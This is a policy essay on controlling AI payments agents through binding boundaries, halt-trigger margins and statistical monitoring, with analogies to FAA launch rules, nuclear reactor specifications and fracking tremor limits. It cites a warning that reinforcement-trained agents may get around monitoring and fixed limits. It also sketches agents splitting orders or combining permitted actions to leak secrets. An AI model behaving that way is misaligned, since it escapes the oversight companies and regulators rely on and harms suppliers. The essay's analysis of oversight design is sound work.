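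Letting companies propose their own boundaries suits a variety of uses, because the regulator does not have to invent a boundary for every agent. But it does less to address weak incentives. A company that expects to pay $250,000 for a $1 million harm has the same reason to propose a loose boundary as it had to skip the check. Making the boundary binding can strengthen that reason. A company with a tight boundary will breach it more often than a competitor with a loose one, so if each breach brings a fine, the more careful company may pay more.

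Someone other than the company therefore has to judge the proposal. Coglianese and Crum mention having a regulator approve the company's management plan as an option for systems with a bad record. The regulator knows less about the manufacturer's suppliers than the manufacturer does, but it can compare a hundred companies' proposals and question the one with an unusually high ceiling. It may also know about risks that the company has missed. In an extension of his 1983 model, Shavell assumes that each company knows its own circumstances but only the regulator knows about a danger common to all of them. Companies that underestimate this danger tend to take too little care, and regulation can correct that. A regulator that has received reports of forged invoices from twenty companies is in a similar position when the twenty-first submits its plan.

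Approval also takes time and skilled staff, and a regulator with neither might approve whatever it receives. The regulator could sensibly set minimum boundaries on actions that many agents share, such as payments, and let companies propose the rest. These minimums would limit the damage from a careless proposal even if nobody examined the proposal closely.

### Better monitoring instead

Better detection is the obvious remedy for harms that nobody sees. If the chance of detection rose from 5% to 20%, the expected penalty for a $1 million harm by the company worth $5 million would reach the full $1 million. Random checks of payments, separate logins and comparisons with the original contract price could all help. If they were cheap enough, they might make some boundaries unnecessary, and they would avoid delaying honest suppliers.

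Better monitoring cannot solve the problem when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. If the agent could cause $10 million in losses, the company would face a penalty of at most $5 million even if detection were certain. Monitoring also comes too late for some harm. A perfect record of the email to the impostor would let the manufacturer warn its supplier but would not retrieve the bank details. People can also see a warning without recognising it, as happened at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face.

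Companies may also prefer not to monitor. Reed and colleagues observe that minimal monitoring lets a company plausibly claim it did not know about a problem, while thorough monitoring creates evidence against it and may oblige it to intervene. If the manufacturer never compares its deductions across suppliers, it probably keeps the money it owes them. The law can reduce this temptation by requiring the comparison, but that requirement is a rule about conduct.

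The agent may also interfere with monitoring. Reed and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for reaching its goals, may encourage agents to get around both monitoring and fixed limits. They conclude that a company cannot rely only on reviewing an agent's decisions and must also use technical means to restrict what the agent can do. Monitoring is still useful alongside those restrictions because it can reveal harm they were not designed to prevent.

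### Keeping the duty about results

Even if boundaries work where the duty about results is weak, the duty is worth keeping, because a company that only has to obey boundaries has no financial reason to reduce the harm that remains. For example, a manufacturer with perfectly verified bank accounts could still take unauthorised discounts from its suppliers. Shavell notes in his 1986 article that regulation also fails to discourage excessive activity, because a company that follows the rules does not pay for the losses it still causes.

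A numerical example in Shavell's 1983 article shows how a safety standard and liability can complement each other. Each company could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, and only the company knows the amount. If the regulator relies on a safety standard alone, the best standard requires every company to spend $86.12 on care. That is too much for the less dangerous companies and too little for the more dangerous ones. If companies are also liable, have $80,000 in assets and face a 90% chance of a lawsuit, the best standard falls to $70. The more dangerous companies spend more than $70 because they fear having to pay damages, so the regulator can require less of the others.

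In the same example, when companies have $60,000 in assets and face a 50% chance of a lawsuit, the best standard returns to $86.12 and liability adds nothing, because no company would spend more than the standard requires. A 5% chance of detection would weaken the threat of liability much further. Taken literally, the model implies that a duty about results has practically no effect when harm is well hidden.

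But the model gives every company the same chance of being sued, while a single agent can cause both obvious harms and harms that nobody notices. If the payments agent deletes a supplier's order records, the supplier will probably complain that day. The duty can deter that kind of failure even if it does little about small overcharges. It also covers failures that nobody thought to write a boundary for, and it costs little until somebody brings a claim.

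Another reason to let companies escape liability if they obey the boundaries is that courts make mistakes. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue that the risk of a wrong judgment can discourage companies from doing things that would benefit society. They conclude that compliance with a safety standard should sometimes rule out liability completely and at other times only reduce the penalty. This could matter for small firms that would benefit from an AI agent but could not survive a mistaken judgment against them.

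A lawmaker could accept that argument only for the risk that a boundary addresses. If a fraudster deceived the manufacturer even though it had verified the account properly, the law might excuse the payment. But the verification would be no defence to a claim about the $15 discounts, because checking an account number doesn't show whether the amount is right.

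## Perimeter rules: what a boundary can be drawn around

A perimeter rule specifies the party it binds, an observable feature of that party's actions, and the allowed values of that feature. If a payments agent may pay only verified accounts, the feature is the account number and the allowed values are the numbers on the company's list. The company uses the account number as a proxy for whether the debt is genuine.

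A perimeter rule must be specific before anyone can apply it. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) recommends stating who acts, what type of action is covered, what the action affects, and when the software should allow it, refuse it or ask a person. The rule should also name the record the software keeps and the person who answers for it.

### What a boundary can limit

A boundary can limit at least seven features of an activity. The table gives an invented example of each for the payments agent.

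| Feature | Example | What the software checks |
|---|---|---|
| Place | The agent may connect only to the company's accounts system, bank and mailbox | Address of the system |
| Type of action | It may request payments but not change a supplier's stored bank details | Name of the requested tool |
| Counterparty | It may pay only verified accounts | Account number |
| Amount | It may pay up to $4,000 at a time without an employee's approval | Sum requested |
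| Rate | It may make one payment a minute | Time since the last payment |
| Duration | An employee's approval lapses after 24 hours | Time since the approval |
| Condition of the equipment | It may pay only while the payment software can read the accounts system | Whether the connection works |

The manufacturer's $50,000 ceiling on unreconciled payments also limits an amount, but it applies to a running total. It can stop a build-up of small payments that the $4,000 limit would let through, as long as the record of earlier payments is correct.

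Limits on the condition of equipment are common where machinery is dangerous, as in the operating limits of nuclear plants. They are easy to overlook in software, where the equipment includes the records and connections that every other boundary depends on.

### Four tests of a good boundary

A good boundary passes four tests:

- Somebody can check it before the action takes effect.
- Two inspectors with the same records would agree on whether the party crossed it.
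- Crossing it goes with a higher risk of harm.
- The regulated party cannot move it unnoticed.

Koch uses similar criteria to decide which rules software should enforce while an agent is running. In one example, a purchasing agent may order only from approved vendors and needs a person's approval for orders above €5,000. Software can check both conditions before an order goes out. The company also wants the agent to rank suppliers in a way that is "fair, explainable, and contestable". Koch leaves that to audits and human review, because two honest reviewers could disagree about what is fair.

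Rocket engineers have faced the same problems. The FAA's *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021), guidance from the US aviation regulator on when to end a rocket's flight, warns against a rule that applies if the vehicle "will pose a hazard to a location", because nobody can check in advance whether it will. Operators may keep a rule to end the flight when the rocket is "obviously erratic" as a precaution against unforeseen failures, but for foreseeable failures they need measurements, such as how fast the rocket is rotating.

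A boundary can be clear but unrelated to risk. Suppose 30% of forged invoices name an unverified account, but only 2% of genuine ones do. Unverified accounts are 15 times as common among forgeries, so a rule against paying them makes sense. If 2% of both kinds arrived on a public holiday, a ban on paying invoices that arrived on holidays would be just as easy to enforce but useless for separating forged invoices from genuine ones.

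The boundaries that are easiest to check are often further from the harm. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) discuss this trade-off for decisions about developing and releasing advanced models. They consider limits on risk more principled than limits on a model's capabilities, but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend that developers use risk limits to help set capability limits, then rely mainly on the capability limits when deciding.

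Finally, even a well-chosen boundary fails if the regulated party can shift it. An agent that can add accounts to the verified list can pay anyone without breaking the rule. Koch notes that a list of approved vendors is much easier to enforce if the agent has access only to purchasing tools and limited credentials. The company can also move the boundary, for example by quietly accepting an email instead of a telephone call as verification. The list would look the same to an inspector but protect suppliers less. A regulator could require the company to file its definition of "verified" and report any change.

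### How rocket launch rules derive boundaries from risk

US rules for commercial rocket launches show in detail how to turn a duty about results into boundaries that a machine can check. FAA (2026) announced in March that a single set of rules, Part 450, would now govern all launch and reentry licensing. *Safety Requirements* (eCFR, as of August 2026) allows an operator to launch only if the expected number of public casualties is no more than 1 in 10,000. The risk to any one member of the public must not exceed one in a million per launch. People in aircraft and workers at neighbouring sites have separate limits.

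To find the expected number of casualties, the operator multiplies the chance of each kind of failure by the average number of people it would hurt, then adds the results. If a rocket has a 2% chance of a failure that would hurt 0.004 people on average, the expected number is 0.00008, which is within the limit of 0.0001.

This duty leaves the operator free to choose a safer rocket, a more remote route or a launch site with fewer people nearby. But nobody can observe during a flight whether the operator is meeting it. A rocket that reaches orbit safely may have carried ten times the permitted risk, and even a hundred safe flights would be weak evidence about a limit of 1 in 10,000.

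An average can also hide a rare disaster. A failure with a one-in-a-million chance of hurting 50 people adds only 0.00005 to the expected number of people hurt. Part 450 therefore separately requires operators to protect people from "high consequence events" in uncontrolled areas, meaning land that neither the operator nor its partners control. An operator can show that no reasonably foreseeable failure would hurt more than 0.001 people on average if it happened, prove that the vehicle is reliable enough, or be ready to abort the flight. An operator whose vehicle could have the failure described above cannot use the first option.

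An operator that relies on aborts has to set flight safety limits, which define when an abort must begin. The FAA guidance describes one way to derive them, which works roughly as follows:

1. The operator simulates every kind of flight that could still achieve at least one of the mission's objectives.
2. It simulates malfunctions and calculates where the debris would fall. The area for each breakup must contain all the hazardous debris with at least 97% confidence.
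3. It measures how long an abort takes, including delays in the sensors, software, radio links and any human decision.
4. It draws the limits far enough from people to allow for that delay.
5. It recalculates the risk with the limits in place, including the chance that the abort system fails, and adjusts the limits if the risk is still too high.

Many of these limits apply to the rocket's impact point, the place where it would come down if its engines stopped at that moment. If the impact point is moving toward a town at 2 kilometres a second and an abort takes three seconds, the point will travel another 6 kilometres after crossing the limit.

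During the flight, the abort system must act when valid, real-time data show that the rocket has crossed a limit. The operator cannot keep flying even if the rocket would probably miss the town. Depending on the vehicle, an abort ranges from a pilot choosing another landing site to a computer destroying the rocket.

Some limits work more like gates. Before a rocket flies over a populated continent, its tank pressure, acceleration and other critical measurements must be within ranges that the operator set beforehand. If they aren't, because an engine is failing for instance, the rocket must end its flight over the sea. The payments agent could have a similar gate that lets it start each day's payments only after staff have reconciled the previous day's.

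These limits can be checked consistently, because two computers given the same position and velocity should reach the same answer. They are less well protected against changes by the operator, which shows the FAA its method for a representative mission and then applies that method to each flight. The FAA therefore depends on the operator to use the same assumptions every time.

### When the tracking data stop

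An abort system needs tracking data to check whether a rocket is within its limits. Part 450 requires an abort if those data are invalid and further flight could take the rocket across a limit, so the operator may have to destroy a rocket that is flying normally.

The FAA explains that nobody can tell at the time why the data stopped. A sensor may have dropped out briefly, which is harmless. The rocket may already have broken up, so an abort would achieve nothing. Or the fault that cut off the data may also have sent the rocket off course. An abort may save lives if the rocket is heading for a city, but if only a sensor dropped out, it adds risk, because debris could hit ships or aircraft even over open ocean.

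The FAA's solution is a countdown that starts when all tracking data disappear. The system aborts the flight if the countdown reaches zero before the data return. To set its length, the operator simulates failures that begin at the moment of data loss and discards those in which the rocket would break up before reaching a limit. The countdown may last no longer than the shortest time the rocket takes to reach a limit in the remaining simulations. If three simulated failures reached a limit after 9, 12 and 20 seconds, the countdown could last at most 9 seconds.

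The countdown must also outlast ordinary gaps in the data. If a satellite navigation signal might take 12 seconds to return, a 9-second timer would destroy healthy rockets, so the operator has to refine its analysis, move the limits or change the mission.

The right delay also depends on the rocket's last known state. If the rocket was outside the range of useful flights, the abort should normally be immediate. If it was flying normally over a populated area, the operator should wait until it would have passed the area, because an abort would drop debris on the people below. Once the rocket can no longer reach any limit, missing data do not justify an abort.

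Missing data are therefore a reason to stop when a fault could cause harm before anybody saw it. The same calculation applies if the payments agent loses its connection to the accounts system with $38,000 in unreconciled payments. At one $4,000 payment a minute, the total could reach the $50,000 ceiling in about three minutes, so the agent should hold payments by then. If it kept its own count of what it had sent, it could safely continue for longer. The FAA similarly lets a flight continue on partial data if they show that the rocket is still behaving normally.

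The agent's case is easier because a payment can usually wait an hour with little harm, while a rocket cannot wait in mid-air for engineers to repair a radio link. The manufacturer could reasonably hold all payments as soon as the connection failed, without any countdown.

### Changes proposed in 2026

The launch rules are under revision. An executive order of August 2025 directed the Secretary of Transportation to reconsider Part 450. In March 2026 the FAA Aerospace Rulemaking Committee, whose members come from industry and government, made dozens of recommendations in its *Launch and Reentry License Requirements Improvement Aerospace Rulemaking Committee Recommendation Report* (2026), including a definition of "high consequence event" and a continual review of the risk limits. The FAA then proposed five changes in October. According to ExecutiveGov's *Sean Duffy Unveils 5 FAA Rules to Streamline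 Space Licensing*, they concern safety analyses, lightning, physical containment and electronic applications, and would not change the abort rule.

Three further proposals, published on 9 November, concern aborts and high consequence events. Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026) reports that none is in force and the FAA is taking comments until 9 December. A separate final rule took effect on 9 November, but it corrects errors and, according to the FAA, changes no obligations.

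One proposal shows that people can disagree about how to apply even a numerical limit. The FAA's Part 450 requires flight safety limits that keep expected casualties at or below 0.01 if the rocket goes off course. Some applicants thought they had to calculate this once for aborted flights and again for flights that strayed too far without an abort, while others calculated a single figure. FAA guidance did not settle which approach was correct.

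The two readings can give opposite answers. Suppose 90% of the flights with a certain failure end in an abort that would hurt 0.004 people on average, and the other 10% stray and would hurt 0.03. If the outcomes are calculated separately, 0.03 is three times the limit. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.004 + 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.0066, which is under the limit. The FAA proposes to require the single average. This would make the boundary clearer, but it would let frequent, fairly safe aborts offset a rarer and more dangerous outcome.

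The FAA also proposes changing when an operator may switch the abort system off. At present, an operator may stop using aborts to protect against high consequence events only if an abort would make no material difference for the rest of the flight. The FAA would apply this condition to each phase separately, so an operator could switch the system off for one phase and on again for the next. That would avoid pointless aborts, but safety would also depend on the system coming back on.

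The remaining proposal covers vehicles that fall from orbit uncontrolled. An operator could show that the vehicle would break into pieces too scattered to hurt several people at once, rather than calculate casualties for each failure. The FAA expects this to save each applicant about 60 hours of engineering work and says it would be equally safe. Ryan (2026) notes in *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* that a broader overhaul of launch licensing is due in 2027.

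### When every step is permitted

The payments agent can do harm without crossing any of its boundaries, by combining actions that are each permitted. It may read every supplier's contract, because it has to check invoices against them, and it may email any supplier about a discrepancy. If a steel supplier disputes a price, the agent could leak a trade secret by replying with the confidential price in a competitor's contract.

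The boundaries were too wide because each applied to one action at a time. Koch warns that an agent may look harmless at every step and still produce an unacceptable result. The €5,000 approval limit has the same weakness, since an agent could split a €12,000 purchase into three orders of €4,000. A weekly limit on total spending with each vendor would catch the split orders. The company could stop the leak by forbidding the agent from emailing one supplier after reading another's contract during the same task.

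That would also block useful messages. If a haulier damaged a load of steel, the agent might need to read both companies' contracts and write to each of them. The new rule would also not prevent harmful combinations nobody had thought of. Software can enforce some limits on sequences of actions, as the formal theory of enforceable policies explains, but somebody has to specify the sequences first.

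Rockets have less of this problem because their current position and velocity largely determine where they will come down. No similar pair of measurements exists for an agent. The same email may be harmless or damaging depending on what the agent read an hour earlier, so a program that checks only the email cannot distinguish the two cases.

A limit on the risk of each launch does not control the total risk across launches. According to *Cleared For Takeoff* (2026), an article from the law firm Wiley, US policy aims for the capacity to handle 1,000 launches and reentries a year by 2030. If each carried the maximum permitted risk of 1 in 10,000, the expected number of casualties would be 0.1 a year. ExecutiveGov reports that the government expects 10,000 licensed launches and reentries a year by 2035, which would raise the figure to one a year even if every operator stayed within the limit.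 The real figure should be lower because many flights carry less than the maximum risk.

The duty about results has to cover the leaked price, because the company broke no other rule. But the duty has little effect if the competitor never finds out.

### When crossing the boundary would prevent harm

A boundary can also be too narrow. Because aborting a rocket flight is itself dangerous, Part 450 requires engineers to design flight safety limits so that an abort does not put the public at greater risk than letting the flight continue. The FAA gives the example of a rocket launched from the US east coast that strays near Bermuda. If the edge of the useful range of flights passed over the island, an abort at that edge would drop debris on the people living there. The operator can move the limit further out, so that the rocket clears the island before the abort.

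Leaving the planned route is not enough to justify an abort either. In January 2018 an Ariane 5 rocket flew in the wrong direction, an error that usually comes from incorrect software inputs. The FAA cites it as an example of a flight that may be otherwise healthy. Under US rules, such a flight should continue if its actual route meets the limit on public risk. In both examples, engineers decide before launch where a flight may cross the boundary, so nobody has to argue for an exception during the flight.

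The payments agent faces a similar problem when a supplier's bank details change. Suppose a haulier emails on a Friday afternoon to say that thieves have taken over its bank account. It asks for the $3,800 due that day to go to a new account so that it can pay its drivers. The story is true, but the new account is unverified, so the payment software blocks the transfer and the drivers go unpaid over the weekend, a harm that crossing the boundary would have prevented.

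But a fraudster would send the same email. Suppose paying a fraudulent request loses $4,000, while refusing a genuine one costs the supplier $40. Refusing every request does less harm than paying every one if more than about 1 in 100 is fraudulent (40 ÷ 4,040). Letting the agent decide which emails to believe would remove the protection, because fraudsters are good at writing convincing emails.

A better solution is to provide an authorised way through the boundary, such as an on-call employee who could verify the new account by telephone that evening. This would remove most of the unnecessary delay without moving the boundary. The boundary alone requires only that the agent refuse, but the duty about results gives the company a reason to pay for the on-call employee.

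In the meantime, the haulier's old account is still on the verified list. If the agent pays the $3,800 into it, the thieves get the money even though the agent has stayed within every boundary. The company could add a rule that suspends an account whenever someone reports it stolen, but then anyone could delay a supplier's payments by sending a false report. Without that rule, only the duty about results covers the payment, and the manufacturer would breach it by paying the thieves after the haulier's warning.

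## Where to set a halt trigger

A halt trigger should be set some margin before the limit it protects. The right margin depends on how fast the activity can move, how long a stop takes and how far the measurements can be wrong. It also depends on who suffers from each kind of mistake, because an earlier trigger causes more false halts but fewer missed ones.

### Nested limits in a nuclear licence

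A US nuclear reactor's operating licence includes technical specifications, which are limits derived from the plant's safety analysis. The rule governing them dates from 1968, and its current text is in eCFR's *Technical specifications*.

A safety limit protects a barrier against the release of radioactivity, such as the vessel and pipes that hold the reactor's cooling water. If the reactor exceeds a safety limit, the owner must shut it down, find out why, and get permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before restarting it. The owner must also choose a setting at which equipment acts automatically, early enough to correct the problem before the reactor reaches the limit.

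Conditions for operation specify the minimum equipment that must be working for the plant to run safely. When a plant does not meet a condition, the owner must shut the reactor down or follow a remedy that the licence permits.

Cooling water pressure is an example of how these values nest. The NRC publishes standard specifications for Westinghouse reactors, with generic numbers that each plant replaces with its own. The normal pressure below comes from a separate NRC description of a pressure control system.

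| Pressure (pounds per square inch, or psi, above atmospheric) | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 2,235 | Normal operation |
| 2,385 | Setting for automatic shutdown |
| 2,396 | Highest value at which a test may find that setting |
| 2,735 | Safety limit |

The automatic shutdown triggers at 150 psi above normal pressure, which is 350 psi below the safety limit. If the shutdown fails or doesn't stop the pressure from rising, safety valves open.

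When a nuclear reactor no longer meets a condition for operation, staff usually have a fixed time to respond. In some safety systems, if one of several measuring channels fails, staff have 72 hours to switch it to its tripped state, in which it counts as a vote for protective action. If they miss that deadline, they have six hours to bring the reactor to hot standby, where the nuclear reaction no longer sustains itself. If the licence specifies no remedy, staff must start shutting down within one hour, reach hot standby within seven and reach cold shutdown within 37.

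A reactor with one failed channel has lost a backup, even if it is in no immediate danger. The NRC said in 1980 that these conditions generally require every redundant part of a safety system to work, so that the system can still do its job after a single failure. Missing a required test also counts as breaking a condition, but staff get at least a day to run it if they expect the equipment to pass.

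The manufacturer could set limits on its payments agent in the same way. The $50,000 ceiling on unreconciled payments would be the safety limit, and the agent would halt automatically at a lower amount. A condition for operation might require two separate counts of unreconciled payments, one from the bank's records and one from the company's books. If one count failed, staff might have four hours to repair it before the agent had to stop.

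### Instrument error and delay

NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2014), a staff draft, distinguishes the pressure at which equipment is set to act from the pressure at which it actually acts, which is the setting plus an unknown error. If a sensor reads 20 psi too low, a shutdown set for 2,385 psi happens at 2,405 psi.

Some plants chose shutdown settings that left no room for drift, the gradual change in an instrument's readings. According to ISA (2006), the engineering society that writes the industry's standard, some owners chose a setting equal to the licence limit. Others chose one so close to the end of the instrument's range that drift carried the setting off the scale, and the automatic shutdown could then never act. ISA (2000) traces the standard to the mid-1970s, when plants filed many incident reports about settings that did not allow properly for drift.

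The final guide, NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021), endorses a version of the standard that sets the size of the allowance for random error. For each source of error, engineers must estimate a range that they are 95% confident covers 95% of cases. The 2014 draft had also concluded that error should carry a reactor past the limit used in its safety analysis at most 2.5% of the time, because half of the errors outside the range would make the equipment act early, which is safe. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, objected that the draft should not require this much margin.

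A trigger setting needs a separate allowance for delay. At one nuclear plant, the instruments have up to 1.15 seconds to respond to high pressure. The Westinghouse specifications then allow 2.2 seconds for the control rods, which absorb neutrons and stop the reaction, to fall most of the way into the core. If pressure rose by 50 psi a second, it would climb about 170 psi during those delays, so a trigger set 100 psi below the safety limit would be too high even with perfect sensors.

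### The margin formula

A general formula combines these allowances:

trigger = limit − (fastest rate of approach × time to detect and stop) − measurement error

Suppose the manufacturer caps its agent's payments at $400 a minute. A monitoring program adds up the unreconciled payments every four minutes and needs one more minute to cut off the agent's access to the bank. The total may be wrong by $3,000. The trigger is then $50,000 − ($400 × 5) − $3,000 = $45,000.

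The formula uses the fastest rate because a fault can make an agent work faster than usual. If the company used a normal rate of $50 a minute instead, the trigger would be $46,750, and a fault that sent payments at full speed could then take the true total to $51,750. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews objections that AI and nuclear technology are too different to compare. One difference matters here. Physics limits how fast pressure can rise in a reactor, but an agent may have no natural top speed, so the company has to impose one. If the agent could send $4,000 a minute, the trigger would have to fall to $27,000.

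The $3,000 error might combine, for example, $1,800 from late bank records and $2,400 from currency conversion. If the two errors are independent, they will rarely both be at their worst, so engineers combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares: √(1,800² + 2,400²) = 3,000. The NRC's 2014 draft accepts this method only for independent errors that follow a bell curve. If both errors grow at the end of the month, when the company is busiest, the company should add them, which makes the error $4,200 and the trigger $43,800.

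The formula also assumes that a stop never takes longer than five minutes. Engineers in the process industries often add a safety margin. InstMC, a British professional body for measurement and control, describes a rule of thumb in which a safety system should respond in less than half the time between its trigger and the harm, although it asks what that figure is based on. For the agent, the rule would allow ten minutes for a five-minute stop, which puts the trigger just under $43,000.

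A lower trigger can interfere with ordinary business. If unreconciled payments normally reach $46,000 on Fridays, a trigger at $45,000 stops the agent every Friday, and staff will soon want to raise it. For reactors, the 2014 draft strongly discourages owners from shrinking the margin and advises them to consider better instruments or more frequent calibration first. The manufacturer could similarly speed up its monitoring. If detecting and stopping took one minute, the trigger could safely rise to $46,600, above the Friday peak. If the software checked the total before sending each payment, the delay would disappear and the trigger could be $47,000.

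### Triggers that count events

The formula needs a quantity that moves toward a limit. Many warning signs are separate events, such as payments to a new supplier at an unusual hour, and a few of them happen even when the agent is working properly. The company has to decide how many are too many. (These events are also only a stand-in for harm, which brings problems of its own.)

Suppose the monitoring software flags an average of 2 acts a day by a sound agent, and the agent halts on any day with 8 or more. If flags occur independently and at a steady average rate, the number in a day follows the Poisson distribution. The chance of exactly k flags, when the average is m, is

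e^(−m) × m^k / k!

With m = 2, the chances of 8, 9, 10 and so on add up to 0.11%. Chance alone therefore halts a sound agent about once every two and a half years.

If a fault raises the average to 6 a day, the agent reaches 8 on about 26% of days, so the halt comes after about 4 days on average. About 1 in 20 such agents would run for ten days without a halt.

A false halt every two and a half years seems tolerable for one company. If 10,000 companies used the same rule, they would have about 11 false halts a day. If one of their agents also developed a fault each day, roughly 11 of every 12 halts would be false, and investigators might reasonably start to expect that nothing is wrong.

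A false alarm rate that is acceptable in one setting may be too high in another. The NRC's 2014 draft allows a 5% false alarm rate in tests for suspicious drift in reactor instruments. That may suit an occasional test where an alarm leads to an inspection of one instrument. At the same rate, a daily check on an AI agent would halt it by mistake about 18 times a year.

### When the events are not independent

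The figure of 0.4 false halts a year depends heavily on the assumption that flags are independent. Suppose they arrive in groups of four, because suppliers send invoices in batches and the agent makes the same harmless mistake on a whole batch. If a group arrives every two days on average, the agent still averages 2 flags a day. But two groups in a day are enough to halt it, and that happens on 9% of days, or about 33 times a year.

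The company could count each batch as a single event, which would restore the original calculation with a lower threshold. But a fault affecting one supplier forty times might then count only once.

The average may also change from day to day. If the last working day of the month normally brings 8 flags because the agent handles four times as many invoices, the rule will halt a sound agent on more than half of those days. Counting flags per hundred payments would largely solve this.

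Agents that share a model or a bank can also halt falsely at the same time. If a change in the format of a bank's replies added 4 flags a day to each of the 10,000 agents, about 2,600 would halt on the first day. An average of 11 false halts a day would be little help in planning for a day when thousands of companies need someone to investigate at once.

Even if flags are independent, the company has to estimate the average from limited records. Sixty flags in 30 days average 2 a day, but the true average could plausibly be 2.5, which would make false halts nearly four times as common. A company with only a month of records should treat its calculated rate of false halts as a rough guess.

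### Catching slow drift sooner

A daily count leaves out evidence from earlier days. An agent with 5 flags on Monday, 4 on Tuesday, 6 on Wednesday and 4 on Thursday never reaches a daily trigger of 8, but four days in a row at twice the normal level or more are unlikely to be chance. A sequential test adds up the evidence as it arrives.

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the best-known version during the Second World War, partly so that inspectors could test fewer items. After each observation, the inspector calculates how much more likely the results so far would be if something were wrong than if everything were fine. The inspector stops testing when this ratio is high enough to conclude that there is a fault, or low enough to conclude that there is none.

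For example, the manufacturer might want to tell a sound agent that averages 2 flags a day from a faulty one that averages 4. A day with x flags multiplies the ratio by 2^x / e², or about 2^x / 7.4. A day with 5 flags multiplies it by 4.3, and a day with 2 roughly halves it. If the manufacturer accepts a 1% chance of judging a sound agent faulty and a 5% chance of judging a faulty one sound, then by Wald's approximation it should conclude that the agent is faulty when the ratio reaches 95 and sound when the ratio falls to about 1/20. Four days with 5 flags each would be enough to conclude that the agent is faulty.

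Wald's test stops once it reaches a decision, but an agent that is sound today may develop a fault next month. In 1954, E. S. Page published a method for continuous monitoring, now called CUSUM (cumulative sum). It keeps a running score that rises with evidence of a fault and cannot fall below zero, so a long good record doesn't offset later evidence of a fault.

In this example, 3 flags in a day are almost neutral evidence, since 2³ / 7.4 is close to 1. Each day, the software can therefore add the number of flags to the score and subtract 3, resetting the score to zero if it becomes negative. The agent halts when the score reaches 7. Over the four days above, the score would be 2, 3, 6 and 7, so the agent would halt on Thursday.

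With independent flags, the two rules cause almost the same number of false halts but differ in how quickly they catch a fault:

| Rule | False halts a year (average of 2 flags a day) | Days to halt (average of 4) | Days to halt (average of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or more flags in one day | 0.4 | 20 | 3.9 |
| Cumulative score of 7 | 0.4 | 7 | 2.9 |

The cumulative score's advantage is greatest for small changes, which a daily count often misses. It can be slower when trouble is sudden, because a single day with 8 flags raises it only from 0 to 5. A company could use both rules and accept somewhat more false halts.

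Flags that arrive in groups distort a cumulative score too. The score also needs a fixed reference, so the software should not increase the amount it subtracts each day as the agent's average rises. No test of this kind can detect a fault that produces no flags, such as a $15 discount that the monitoring software classifies as correct.

### Who pays for the mistakes

A false halt takes up the manufacturer's staff time and delays payments to its suppliers. A missed halt may hurt people who have no say in where the trigger is set. A company that considers only the harm to itself may therefore choose a different threshold from the one that does the least harm overall.

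Suppose a false halt costs the manufacturer $1,000, the agent develops a fault once a year, and a faulty agent does $10,000 of harm a day, all of it to suppliers. As before, the company expects to pay for only 5% of that harm. If the sound and faulty agents average 2 and 6 flags a day, the yearly costs are:

| Flags that cause a halt | False halts a year | Days to catch a fault | Company's expected cost | Cost to everyone |
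|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.0 | 1.8 | $6,900 | $24,100 |
| 7 | 1.7 | 2.5 | $2,900 | $27,100 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 3.9 | $2,400 | $39,500 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 6.5 | $3,400 | $65,500 |

The company would set the threshold at 8, although 6 has the lowest total cost, because it does not expect to pay for 95% of the harm. More serious harm would justify an even lower threshold.

But false halts can cost outsiders money too. If each one also cost suppliers $1,000 in late payments, the best threshold would rise from 6 to 7. A regulator might set the threshold too low if it heard only from victims of faulty agents, or too high if it heard only from companies.

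These calculations need estimates of harm, which a regulator would usually have to get from the company. Koessler and colleagues warn that limits on risk can give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. They consider regulators the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is acceptable, including how to weigh harm against benefits and the cost of precautions. UK nuclear regulation, for example, treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

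A regulator might do better to specify how quickly a trigger must catch a fault than how many flags should set it off. It could require companies to show that an agent averaging 6 flags a day would halt within three days on average. The manufacturer's preferred threshold of 8 would fail. A threshold of 7 would pass with 1.7 false halts a year, and the cumulative score would pass with 0.4. The company would then have a financial reason to adopt the cumulative score, although the regulator would still have to check that the right acts were being flagged.

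## Stopping on a proxy when the harm itself cannot be seen

Counting flagged actions is useful only if the flags are related to harm. Regulators of fracking and fishing also cannot watch the harm they most want to prevent as it develops. A fault that is about to slip lies deep underground, and the decline of a turtle population can take decades to measure. The regulators therefore stop work when they record a small tremor or an accidentally hooked animal.

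### Traffic lights for earthquakes

Fracking companies pump fluid into rock at high pressure to crack it and release gas. The fluid can also make existing faults slip. Many regulators control this risk with a traffic light system. In the British version, a company could pump normally while tremors stayed below local magnitude 0. Between 0 and 0.5 it had to proceed with caution, possibly pumping more slowly, and at 0.5 or above, it had to pause, though people rarely feel a tremor of 0.5. The magnitude scale is logarithmic, so a tremor one unit higher moves the ground ten times as much at the same distance.

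According to the Oil and Gas Authority's *Minor seismic events recorded in the Preston New Road area*, a pause meant stopping injection for 18 hours, reducing the pressure in the well and continuing to monitor. The company could then resume if the tremor was consistent with its agreed plan and the company was still managing the risk properly.

On 21 August 2019 a tremor of about magnitude 1.6 struck Preston New Road, near Blackpool in north-west England, after the energy company Cuadrilla had finished pumping for the day at its fracking site there. DrillOrDrop (2019), a news site that covers the industry, says the plan treated this as a "trailing event", which required a check that the well was intact. Cuadrilla also paused for 18 hours. It pumped again on Friday 23 August, and DrillOrDrop's *Tremors pause fracking again at Cuadrilla's Lancashire shale gas site* (2019) reports a tremor of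 1.05 late that evening and another of 0.53 before dawn.

The largest tremor came on Monday morning, when nobody was pumping. The British Geological Survey's *Induced seismicity update at Preston New Road, Lancashire* (2019) gives its magnitude as 2.9, which means the ground moved about 250 times as much as in a magnitude 0.5 tremor. After studying reports from residents, the Survey raised its rating of the shaking from "strong" to "slightly damaging".

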